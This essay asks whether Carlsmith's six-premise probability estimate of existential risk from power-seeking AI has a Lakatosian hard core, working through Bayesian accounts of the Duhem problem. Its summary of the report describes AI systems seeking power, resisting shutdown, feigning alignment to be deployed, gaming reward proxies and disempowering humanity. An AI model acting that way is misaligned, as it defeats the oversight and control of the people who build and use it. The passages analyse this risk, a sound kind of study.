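# Does a premise-by-premise probability estimate of AI risk have a hard core?

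## What is a hard core, and why look for one in an estimate of AI risk?

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could cause one, and a few have tried to estimate the probability. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives one of the more detailed estimates. It splits the argument into six premises. The first is that people will be able to build sufficiently capable AI systems by 2070, and the last is that losing power to such systems would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, multiplied the six, and arrived at about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%.

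The term "hard core" comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1978), Imre Lakatos held that scientists work in research programmes rather than testing theories one at a time and dropping those that fail. The members of a programme agree to keep certain central claims, its hard core, even when predictions fail. Newton's laws served as a hard core in astronomy for two centuries.

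If Carlsmith's argument has a hard core, the published probabilities could rise and fall for decades without any change in the claims that matter most. Otherwise, a reader can check each premise separately and calculate the overall probability from the results.

### Why a failed prediction does not say what is wrong

Lakatos started from a point of logic that the French physicist Pierre Duhem had made in 1905. A general theory rarely implies anything observable by itself. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation, taken alone, imply nothing about where a planet will appear tonight. To get a prediction an astronomer must add the masses and positions of the bodies concerned, some optics for the telescope, and the assumption that nothing else is pulling on the planet. Write T for the theory, A for all these auxiliary hypotheses together, and O for the predicted observation. The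 reasoning after a failure then runs:

1. If T and A are both true, astronomers will observe O.
2. They do not observe O.
3. Therefore T and A are not both true.

The conclusion is that something in the conjunction is false. It does not show which part, and an astronomer can always keep T by changing A. Lakatos thought the assumption that nothing else is at work was especially troublesome, because it denies that any further cause exists anywhere in the universe, and nobody can establish that by observation.

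Uranus put astronomers in this position. Jean Baptiste Delambre published tables of its predicted positions in 1792, but observations then began to differ from the tables, according to MacTutor's *Mathematical discovery of planets*. Astronomers could logically have concluded that Newton's law of gravitation fails so far from the sun. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge instead kept the law and gave up an item in A, the assumption that the list of planets was complete. They used the irregularities in Uranus's orbit to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be to cause them. On the night of 23–24 September 1846, as NASA recounts, Johann Gottfried Galle used Le Verrier's figures to point the Berlin Observatory's telescope and found Neptune about one degree from the calculated position. Neptune was not on the star map that his assistant, Heinrich d'Arrest, was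 comparing with what Galle saw.

### The hard core and its protective belt

Lakatos calls the four laws the hard core of the Newtonian programme. Around the core is a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, including the number of planets, their masses, the refraction of light in the atmosphere, and the reliability of the instruments. When a prediction fails, scientists change the belt. They do so under a rule called the negative heuristic, which, in Lakatos's words, "forbids us to direct the *modus tollens*" (the form of inference set out above) at the core. Le Verrier and Adams followed this rule when they added a planet and kept the law of gravitation.

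A programme also has a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out plan for which problems to take up and how to develop the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed point-like sun. This model violated his own third law, so he let both bodies revolve round their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, gave the bodies size, set them spinning, and finally let the planets pull on one another. Hardly any of these steps responded to an observation that didn't fit the model. Lakatos stressed that Newton must have known his early models were false and foreseen roughly how he would replace them. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, the plan already included the option of looking for another body.

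Proponents of a theory protect its hard core by decision. Many Newtonians did feel sure of the four laws, but Lakatos called the core "irrefutable" only "by the methodological decision of its proponents", and he regarded every scientific statement as fallible. In a 1973 radio lecture he went further, saying that a theory's scientific value doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. He remarked that Newton himself never believed that bodies attract each other at a distance. Certainty and decision are therefore separate ways to protect a claim from refutation. A person protects a claim by certainty when no evidence could lower her confidence in it, and by decision when she follows a rule of blaming other claims for every failure. She can follow that rule while privately doubting the claim.

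A core is also hard to refute because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out, its claims often have no observable consequences until somebody adds auxiliary hypotheses, so observations cannot contradict them directly. Lakatos thought that a core forms slowly, by trial and error, so a young programme may have one whose claims its members cannot yet list.

All this could excuse stubbornness, so Lakatos needed a way to tell Newton's followers from people who merely explain away their failures. He judged a programme by the series of theories it produces as its members revise the belt. The series is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some fact that nobody had reason to expect, and empirically progressive if observation confirms some of those predictions. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise.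 Le Verrier's change passes easily because it resolved the problem with Uranus and also predicted a new planet in a particular part of the sky. Lakatos's standard example of degeneration was Marxism, whose adherents, he said, explained the rising living standards of workers and the outbreak of revolution in backward Russia only after the event.

He also told an imaginary story in which the search goes badly. A planet strays from its predicted path, and a Newtonian posits a second planet. A telescope finds nothing, so the Newtonian posits a cloud of cosmic dust that hides it. A satellite finds no cloud, so he posits a magnetic field that disturbed the satellite's instruments. He never questions Newton. Each of these moves has the same logical form as Le Verrier's and gives searchers something to look for, but the two cases differ in what the searchers find.

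The orbit of Mercury shows how long it can take to reject a hard core. Mercury's point of closest approach to the sun shifted in a way that Newton's laws could explain only if there were another sizable body, and there was none. Astronomers kept the laws anyway. By Lakatos's count, they accepted Mercury as an anomaly eighty-five years before they accepted it as a refutation, which they did only once they had Einstein's rival theory. Lakatos thought their patience reasonable, but he did set a limit. He wrote that a core "may crumble under certain conditions", chiefly when the programme stops anticipating new facts. However, he asked for confirmed predictions only "intermittently" and gave no timetable. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that one can then always wait a little longer. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl 2024) takes up this complaint and proposes a third,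 neutral category for programmes that are sound but can't be tested because of outside limits, such as the cost of experiments. The lack of a timetable matters for any argument about events decades away, because one would expect a long wait for evidence whether the argument is good or bad.

### Degrees of belief

Carlsmith's probabilities are credences, which are a person's degrees of belief in claims, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Credences are often explained through betting. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow should regard 30 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Two people can have different credences in the same claim without either making an arithmetic mistake, since they may know different things or weigh them differently.

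A conditional credence is the credence that a person has in one claim on the supposition that another is true. The usual notation is P(B | A), for the probability of B given A. To find the credence that several claims are all true, one multiplies conditional credences in order, a procedure known as the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Imagine an astronomer in the summer of 1846 who wonders whether anyone in Berlin will find a new planet beyond Uranus within the year. Her credence that the planet exists is 0.5. If it exists, her credence that it is bright enough for the Berlin telescope is 0.8. If it is also bright enough, her credence that someone there will recognise it in time is 0.5. Her credence that all three are true should be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2.

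Without these suppositions, her credence that the planet exists and is bright enough is only 0.4, because a planet can't be bright enough without existing, and her credence that Berlin will recognise it is 0.2. Multiplying these figures (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) would give 0.04, but that counts her doubt about the planet's existence three times. Carlsmith avoids this by stating each premise after the first on the condition that the earlier ones hold. From here on, "decomposition" means splitting a forecast in this way into premises with conditional credences.

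Bayes' rule governs how credences should change when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it states:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Let H be the existence of the planet and E a report from Berlin, within the year, of an uncharted object near the predicted place. If the planet exists, the astronomer expects such a report with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If it does not exist, a faulty star map might still produce a false report, say with probability 0.05. The overall probability of a report is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225, and if one arrives, her credence in the planet should rise from 0.5 to 0.2 / 0.225, or about 0.89. The change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, in this case 0.4 / 0.05 = 8. If the year ends with no report, her credence should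 fall to about 0.39 by the same rule. The fall is modest because, even if the planet exists, she gave a report within the year a probability of only 0.4.

If she had started with a credence of exactly 1, neither outcome would have changed it, because under Bayes' rule a credence of 1 stays at 1 given any evidence she regards as possible. This is protection by certainty in its exact form, and no starting credence below 1, even 0.99, provides it.

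### The puzzle

Carlsmith's six credences are all below 1. He describes his total as "highly-unstable" and writes that the numbers "should be held very lightly". He encourages readers with different forecasts of when capable enough systems will become feasible to use their own figures. He chose the year 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified, and he says that he would worry much less, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of the premises were false. A Newtonian of 1840 would have said nothing of the kind about the law of gravitation, and might well have had no ready answer if asked what would make him give it up. Carlsmith's conclusion depends on all six premises, so a lower credence in any of them lowers the product unless another credence rises to compensate. The negative heuristic seems to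 protect none of the premises.

A hard core does not require certainty, so that does not settle the matter. A person can put 0.7 on a claim, invite everyone to revise the figure, and still habitually blame something else whenever the evidence turns against the claim. Carlsmith's own text also contains a hint of constancy. Some writers had suggested that the case for AI risk has drifted, and he replied in a footnote that its "basic thrust", the thought that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and might have reasons to disempower humans, has stayed much the same for him. He added that this thrust does not include claims about a sudden leap in AI capabilities, which others treat as essential. Someone defending a hard core would separate core from belt in this way, but so would someone truthfully reporting that a good argument had not needed to change.

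Nobody appears to have published a Lakatosian reading of Carlsmith's report, so the comparison here should not be attributed to either man. Lakatos might have objected to it, since he had little patience with philosophers who rank theories by their probability, and he cited Karl Popper's argument that every theory has a probability of zero, whatever the evidence. But he was criticizing logicians who hoped to calculate how far evidence supports a theory, which is different from stating one's own degree of belief. He also applied his method well beyond physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he seems to have worked out the idea of degeneration on a philosophical programme, Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, before he applied it to science.

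Two answers to the puzzle are worth testing. The first is that part of the argument is still protected from revision, and the revisable numbers distract from it. The protected part might be a premise that no obtainable evidence would shift much, a habit in how Carlsmith revises his estimate, the choice of these six premises over others, or the general view behind them that building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". The second is that the argument is a set of separate empirical claims, each judged on its own evidence, and the overall probability is just the product of their probabilities.

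If the argument is a bundle, then when one premise becomes less likely, Carlsmith's total should fall by roughly the amount the chain rule gives. If it has a core, the total should tend to hold up, because another number rises or a new premise replaces the old one. Such a repair wouldn't in itself discredit the argument, since Le Verrier made one too, but to be a good repair it would have to predict something new, as his did.

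## How does Carlsmith's report get from six premises to 5 percent?

Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as part of its Worldview Investigations project. In the post that announced it, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he described the figures as an "initial stab" and said they reflected his own views, not the organisation's. The estimate covers one kind of disaster, in which people build AI systems that make plans, and some of these systems, pursuing aims their designers did not intend, permanently take power from humans. It leaves out catastrophes caused by people misusing AI or by faulty systems that don't seek power.

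### APS systems and practical PS-alignment

Carlsmith states most of the premises in terms of "APS systems", meaning systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has strategic awareness if it can use that model to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people and its surroundings. For example, such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

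AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is an agentic planner by this definition. But it models only the game, so it has no strategic awareness. A thermostat doesn't plan at all. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't an agentic planner unless it writes such plans to advance some objective of its own.

Carlsmith illustrates a full APS system with an imaginary company that automates the work of its chief executive. One program predicts how much the company would earn under a given plan, and another generates plans that should earn a lot. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. None of the four has the goal of running the company, but together they can make up an APS system. Carlsmith sets the bar for capability below "human-level AI" or "superintelligence",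 and he accepts that some systems that clear it might pose no threat. The low bar makes it more likely that APS systems will become feasible, but less likely that their failures will grow into a catastrophe.

The other term is "practically PS-aligned", where PS stands for power-seeking. Behaviour is misaligned if it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives, not with its competence. In a 2022 talk (*Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*), Carlsmith compared an employee who gives a bad presentation, which is a failure of competence, with one who steals the company's money in some clever way, which is misaligned.

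Not all misaligned behaviour involves seeking power. Carlsmith's example is a system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only town A during certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system has not tried to gain anything. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to calculate better ways to supply town A, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid.

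A system is practically PS-aligned if it does not seek power in unintended ways on any input it will actually receive. It is fully PS-aligned if it would not do so on any physically possible input. Suppose the grid system would resist the engineers only in a storm more severe than any that occurs while it is in service. The system is then practically but not fully PS-aligned, and the same software might fail in a region with worse weather. Practical alignment therefore depends on where and how people use a system as well as on how they built it, which is one reason Carlsmith finds it hard to forecast.

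### The premises and the reasons for each credence

All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each credence after the first is conditional on the earlier premises.

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned if deployed than to build ones that would not be, but that are still superficially attractive to deploy.
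4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them (in 2021 dollars).
5. This power-seeking will scale up until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

**Feasibility (65%).** Carlsmith spends little time on this premise. He bases his figure on his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on Open Philanthropy's research and on expert opinion. The forecasts he cites vary a good deal. A model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which extrapolates from trends in machine learning, put the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had a median date of 2038 for the first artificial general intelligence. In 2017, experts gave a probability of over 30% or over 50%, depending on the question,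 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. They gave only 3% or 10% for the full automation of labour by then, and Carlsmith thinks such inconsistent answers deserve little weight. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but a figure under 10% struck him as "weirdly confident".

**Incentives (80%).** Carlsmith uses "incentive" broadly. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, developers might build APS systems because they want agents that plan, or because the most efficient training methods happen to produce them. Such systems might even be a by-product of training for something else. He puts most weight on usefulness. Running a company or a scientific experiment involves choosing actions for their likely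 results, often with little room for trial and error, and a system that can't do this seems badly limited.

He gives 20% to "false", mostly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out to be less useful than they look. Collections of specialised programs might do the work without adding up to an APS system, or neural networks might do it without planning in his sense. He thinks people have a poor record when they argue that AI will need an ability for a task because humans use it. He found it unclear, for example, whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft in 2021 were planning at all, though one might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning.

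**Difficulty of alignment (40%).** This premise compares two engineering tasks, and Carlsmith gives his longest argument for it. Developers who use machine learning shape a system's objectives indirectly, by rewarding a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system may find another way to earn the reward. One system in a boat-racing game was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle round and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even with a perfect measure, a system may learn the wrong objective. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, the system may learn to find green arrows, and it will go to the wrong place when somebody moves the arrow.

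Carlsmith connects faulty objectives to power-seeking through a hypothesis called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any objective, so a system that plans well but pursues the wrong objective will by default have reasons to acquire them. He treats this as an empirical claim that could be false, for example if training produces systems that pursue bad objectives but never consider plans for gaining power. He names this step as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

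Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult, but still gives 60% to the premise being false. Part of that 60% covers the chance that practical alignment won't be especially hard by the time anyone can build APS systems. Training that selects strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and developers could also limit what a system can do and where people use it. The rest covers the chance that misaligned systems won't be "superficially attractive" to deploy. A system that pretends to be aligned has to care enough about the future to want deployment, stand to gain from it, and avoid detection by people looking for this kind of deception. Without successful deception, he expects ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems in advance, and fear of lawsuits, regulation or personal harm to make companies hesitate to deploy.

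**High-impact failures (65%).** The threshold of $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith quotes estimates that the Chernobyl accident cost about $770 billion, which is below the threshold, and that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. His credence is fairly high because it assumes that the earlier premises are true. In that case, people have strong reasons to build APS systems, and dangerous systems that look appealing are much easier to make than safe ones. Many companies and governments could deploy APS systems, and the less careful among them would put pressure on the rest to keep up.

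He puts the probability that this premise is false at 35%, mainly because he expects smaller failures ("warning shots") to come first. People might respond to these well enough to prevent anything worse. The systems might also have limited abilities or only short-term objectives. And companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a mistake that costs trillions of dollars.

**Disempowerment (40%).** Carlsmith puts 60% on this premise being false because AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without nearly everyone losing control. A system that seeks power might not get it, since it may need computers, money, and human workers or automated factories, and its opponents would have AI tools of their own. He also expects serious failures to provoke product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He mentions as precedents the retreat from nuclear power in countries such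 as the United States after well-publicised accidents, and the general avoidance of human cloning.

On the other hand, if failures have already reached this size, the technical problem has not been solved and things are "looking dire". Rapid progress in AI would leave little time to learn from mistakes. If safe methods are expensive, careful developers will fall behind careless ones. The premise can be true without a single system taking over the world, since many systems could compete with one another and leave humans with no say.

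**Catastrophe (95%).** Carlsmith admits that he hasn't thought very much about whether AI systems taking power would be a catastrophe. It wouldn't be if the systems went on to create a good future, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent beings come to share the right values. He doubts that they do, because a system programmed to try to lose at chess wouldn't come to see that it ought to win just by becoming more intelligent.

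### Multiplying the credences

The chain rule gives the total. In the table, the running product is the probability that a premise and all those before it are true. The last column shows how many percentage points each premise lowers it by.

| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product | Points removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | 65% | 35.0 |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% | 13.0 |
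| 3. Difficulty of alignment | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3 |

About 95 of the 100 points belong to futures in which at least one premise is false. Two premises remove roughly two-thirds of the points: that APS systems will become feasible by 2070, and that aligning them will be much harder than building dangerous ones that are still attractive to deploy. The size of each deduction depends partly on the order of the premises. The disempowerment premise has the same 40% credence as the alignment premise but removes far fewer points, because it comes later, when only 13.5 remain. The order doesn't affect the product, so doubling either credence to 80%, with the others unchanged, would double the final estimate to about 10%.

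The date also lowers the total. Carlsmith notes that his figure would be higher for a later year, or assuming that people develop sufficiently advanced systems. Raising his 65% for feasibility to 100% and keeping the other five credences the same gives 7.9%.

An appendix to the report restates the argument in three premises as a cross-check. It assigns 65% to feasibility (as before), 35% to the claim about the difficulty of alignment, and 20% to the claim that misaligned systems will then disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.55%, which also rounds to 5%.

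The alignment figure is lower here than in the longer version because it no longer supposes strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith thinks that without such incentives a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive. His numbers imply how much less likely. Let x be his credence in the alignment premise if APS systems are feasible but the incentives are weak. Since he gives 80% to strong incentives, the two versions agree if:

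0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × x = 0.35

This makes x equal to 0.15, well below the 0.40 he gives when incentives are strong. The two versions therefore fit together reasonably well, but they are not independent estimates. Carlsmith was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, and he says he tried to keep his probabilities consistent. He doubted that rewording the argument would do much to remove any bias from multiplying many premises. The appendix also reverses both versions, so that each premise is that things will go well, and these give a probability of about 95% for avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

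### How firm is the total?

When Carlsmith put low and high estimates into the calculation, the total ran from about 1% to about 40%. Moderate changes to the credences can produce a range this wide if they all go in the same direction. Six credences of 46% multiply to about 1%, and six of 86% multiply to about 40%. He also drew the credences at random from ranges, which narrowed the spread a little but missed some of the ways errors in different premises might be correlated.

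Carlsmith's central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. He later raised it above that range, to more than 10%, and repeated that figure in a shorter version of the report.

Some of Carlsmith's doubts do not belong to any one premise. The whole story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such detailed visions of the future are generally wrong. He also pointed out that he discussed AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, who were much more worried about it than most people. He says he tried to allow for such doubts "hazily" when he chose the credences. Each number therefore includes some general caution on top of the reasons he gives for it, so a reader who refutes one of those reasons can't calculate exactly how far the number should move.

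Carlsmith did not think his premises were worded precisely enough for a prediction market, where traders need to know exactly what would count as a yes. Damage of more than $1 trillion is a fairly clear test, although somebody would still have to trace the damage to the systems' objectives. "Strong incentives", "much harder" and "superficially attractive" are much less clear, so two people who give different credences to a premise may be judging different claims. He encouraged others to write sharper versions, but warned that too much precision can exclude scenarios that ought to count. He considered the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 less ambiguous than the individual premises.

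The product is also a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, because these could happen even if one of the premises were false. Scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. A system that nobody wanted to deploy might escape from a laboratory, or one that falls short of the APS definition might still seek power. Carlsmith would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for all such cases, bringing his 2021 estimate to between 6% and 7%.

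This small addition helps to explain his remark that he would worry much less if even one premise proved false. By his figures, the route through all six premises accounts for more than two-thirds of the risk from power-seeking AI, and a single false premise rules out that route. The remark commits him to accepting that each premise could be false and that it would matter if it were. If one were false and he still wanted to defend an estimate of about 5%, he would have to find the missing risk in routes to which he had given only a percentage point or two.

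## Can a claim held with less than certainty be protected from evidence?

A claim can escape refutation because people are certain of it, because they have decided not to give it up, or because nobody can get the relevant evidence.

### Certainty, decision and insulation

Even a claim held with high confidence can have almost no protection from evidence. Suppose a traveller is 99% sure that her passport is in her desk drawer, but she opens the drawer and finds it empty. If the passport were there, the chance of her overlooking it might be one in 10,000, so by Bayes' rule her credence should drop to about 1%.

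A museum curator might be 60% confident that an unsigned painting is by Vermeer. When a laboratory finds a pigment that painters did not use until after his death, she says that a restorer must have added it. When X-rays show that the canvas doesn't match Vermeer's others, she says that he must have changed suppliers. She stays at 60% after each report, though she readily admits that she may be wrong. Either explanation could be true, but she is still protecting the attribution by decision, because she always blames something other than the attribution.

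A climatologist might give a credence of 0.4 to the claim that it rained on the site of London on 1 March 3000 BC, based on how often it rains there in March. She would be willing to change her mind, but no daily weather records survive from that time. The claim is insulated from evidence, meaning that nothing anyone can observe would change her credence much.

Insulation can end when methods improve. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte gave the chemical composition of the stars as an example of something people could never know. About twenty-five years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the sun from its light. People can also create insulation on purpose. If the curator refuses to let any laboratory examine the painting, she won't have any results to explain away.

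### Why a credence of 1 never falls

Suppose that someone gives a hypothesis H a credence of exactly 1. Her credence in not-H is then 0, and so is her credence in "E and not-H" for any evidence E. Whatever credence she gives to E must therefore all belong to "E and H", so P(H and E) = P(E). Once she observes E, her credence in H becomes:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1

This holds for any E to which she gave a probability above 0, however badly it fits H. The philosopher John Norton describes updating by Bayes' rule (or "conditioning") as "refute and rescale" in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. Conditioning rules out every possibility that the evidence contradicts, then scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion until they add up to 1. Scaling up a probability of 0 still gives 0, so conditioning can never raise the probability that H is false above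 0.

Many Bayesians therefore follow a principle called regularity, which reserves credence 1 for logical truths, such as "either it will rain tomorrow or it won't", and credence 0 for contradictions. Someone who breaks it is certain about some matter of fact and cannot learn that she was wrong about it. She also regards £1 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if she is right, a bet on which she can lose money but never gain any. A credence of 0.999 corresponds to odds of 999 to 1, so evidence that is 999 times more probable if the claim is false than if it is true will lower it to 0.5.

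Regularity is difficult to satisfy when there are infinitely many possibilities. If a dart is equally likely to hit any of infinitely many points on a board, each point has a probability of 0, even though the dart must hit one of them. Some philosophers respond by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are above 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Weisberg's *Varieties of Bayesianism* lists these among the alternatives to the standard theory.

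A more practical difficulty is that anyone who conditions on E gives E a credence of 1 from then on. An astronomer who conditions on "there is no planet at that spot" can never later suspect that her telescope missed one. She would do better to condition on "the observer reported no planet" and treat the reliability of the observer and the telescope as auxiliary hypotheses, each with a credence below 1. If the report turns out to be misleading, she can then lower her credence in whichever auxiliary was at fault, but she can also use the auxiliaries to excuse any failed prediction.

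### The moon that moved too fast

Psychologists often regard the habit of saving a theory with extra hypotheses as a flaw in human reasoning. Gershman (2019) points out that such hypotheses can also lead to discoveries, such as that of Neptune. Bayesians have tried to show when the habit is reasonable. The philosopher Jon Dorling published the standard case in 1979 and discussed it again in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982).

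Over the centuries the moon appeared to speed up slightly in its orbit. The French astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newtonian theory accounted for the effect, and astronomers celebrated this as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found an error in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected calculation no longer matched the observed figure. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They gave up the assumption that tidal friction and other influences had no significant effect on the earth's rotation. If the earth's rotation slows, the days get longer, and the moon seems to move farther in each one.

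Dorling asked whether the astronomers were being dogmatic. Let T be the relevant part of Newtonian theory, A the assumption that no such disturbance was large enough to matter, and E the observed acceleration, which T and A together rule out. He estimated that before hearing of the conflict, a typical mid-nineteenth-century astronomer would have given T a credence of 0.9 and A a credence of 0.6, and he treated the two as independent.

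Dorling then needed the probability of E in each case. If A is false, an unknown disturbance is at work. Whether T was true or false, he gave this disturbance a 1 in 20 chance of producing an effect in the right direction and within 10% of the observed size. If T is false and A is true, some rival to Newton's theory must explain the moon's motion without any disturbance, and hardly any rival could. Dorling guessed that such theories accounted for about 2% of the credence an astronomer gave to all the alternatives to Newton, including those nobody had thought of. He multiplied this by the same 1 in 20, which gives 1 in 1,000.

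| Case | Credence before | Probability of E | Product | Credence after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The credence in Newtonian theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while the credence in the auxiliary hypothesis falls from 0.6 to 0.003. An astronomer with these credences would have been right to keep Newtonian theory and attribute the anomaly to the tides, and she would not have needed a negative heuristic to reach that conclusion.

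Dorling also ran the calculation for the period when astronomers still believed Laplace. *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter that discusses his 1979 paper, reports that T rises to 0.996 and A to 0.964. The apparent success multiplied the odds on Newton by about 30, whereas the failure divided them by only 1.03. At that rate, it would take about 115 failures to cancel one success, provided that no single rival explained many of them. On these numbers, the occasional confirmed predictions that Lakatos asked for are enough to offset many failures.

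### How much depends on the rivals

In his 1982 paper, Dorling found that T's survival depended less than he had supposed on starting with a higher credence than A. When he raised A's starting credence to 0.99 and left T's at 0.9, T fell to 0.75 and A to about 0.17. When he started T at 0.6 and A at 0.9, T fell only to 0.56, and A still dropped to 0.07. The decisive input was the 2%. Nearly all of Newton's rivals had as much trouble with the moon's motion as Newton did, so it gave astronomers little reason to prefer any of them.

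Michael Strevens separated two effects of this kind in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001). A failed prediction shows that T and A are not both true. The actual observation may also favour some of the remaining cases over others. To isolate the first effect, Strevens conditions only on the falsity of the conjunction:

P(T | not both T and A) = P(T) × P(not A | T) / P(not both T and A)

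With Dorling's starting credences this gives 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46, or 0.78, and the same calculation for A gives 0.13. The refutation alone would have lowered the credence in Newtonian theory by about 0.12, but in Dorling's example it fell by only 0.003 because the theory's rivals failed to explain the moon. Dorling obtained an equivalent formula for crucial experiments, in which the main rival predicts the observed result and so gains whatever credence the theory loses.

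Dorling thought that social theories usually face this less favourable situation. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, and they rose. A Marxist can add an auxiliary hypothesis about the power of organised labour, but most other economic theories already led people to expect a rise. The probability of a rise if Marx was wrong is therefore close to 1, and his theory loses much of its credence however ingenious the auxiliary. Lakatos had faulted Marxists for explaining events only afterwards, but on Dorling's account the theory loses credence because its rivals had made the right prediction.

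Sometimes a failed prediction even counts in a theory's favour. The Einstein–de Haas experiment tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents, and the measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists still accepted the result as strong support, because without such currents they had hardly any reason to expect an effect of that kind. They later explained the missing factor using relativistic quantum mechanics.

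Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied Dorling's method to chemistry in *Scientific Reasoning* (1989). In 1815 William Prout had proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.83 instead of 36, and Prout and his ally Thomas Thomson blamed the measurements. According to *The Duhem Problem*, Howson and Urbach gave Prout's hypothesis a credence of 0.9 and the accuracy of the measurements 0.6. The chlorine result lowered these to 0.878 and 0.073. When Prout's hypothesis started at 0.7, the resulting credences were 0.65 and 0.21.

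But Prout's hypothesis was wrong as he stated it, and chemists on the Continent had always doubted it. Howson and Urbach's results imply that they took the measured weight to be twice as probable if Prout was right and the measurements were poor as if he was wrong. A sceptical chemist who accepted those likelihoods but started with a credence of 0.3 in Prout's hypothesis and 0.9 in the measurements would have ended at 0.08 and 0.83, so both sides could have followed Bayes' rule perfectly and still blamed different things.

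### What the calculation cannot settle

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo objects on this basis in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996). She compares Dorling's calculation to a homework problem in which one is told which hypothesis the scientists blamed and has to find credences that justify their choice. If T and A are swapped throughout, including in the likelihoods, the same arithmetic puts the blame on the theory instead of the auxiliary. Dorling's own check doesn't answer her, because it swapped only the starting credences. She also questions the credence of 0.9 for Newtonian theory, since it leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives, including theories nobody had yet imagined, such as Einstein's in the 1850s.

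Mayo would have scientists investigate the auxiliary instead of relying on their opinions about it. In her account, they may blame the theory only if the auxiliary has already passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed an error if there was one. The astronomers had not tested their assumption about the tides in this way, so they were not justified in concluding that Newton was wrong. To conclude instead that the assumption was false, as Dorling comes close to doing when he gives it a probability of 0.003, they needed positive evidence that tidal friction was slowing the earth.

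The calculation is also hard to apply to evidence that is already known. Astronomers knew about the moon's acceleration long before Adams found Laplace's mistake, but the calculation requires the probability they would have given it before observing it. Dorling had to estimate how they would have bet if they had not known. Mayo finds such imaginary odds hard to take seriously.

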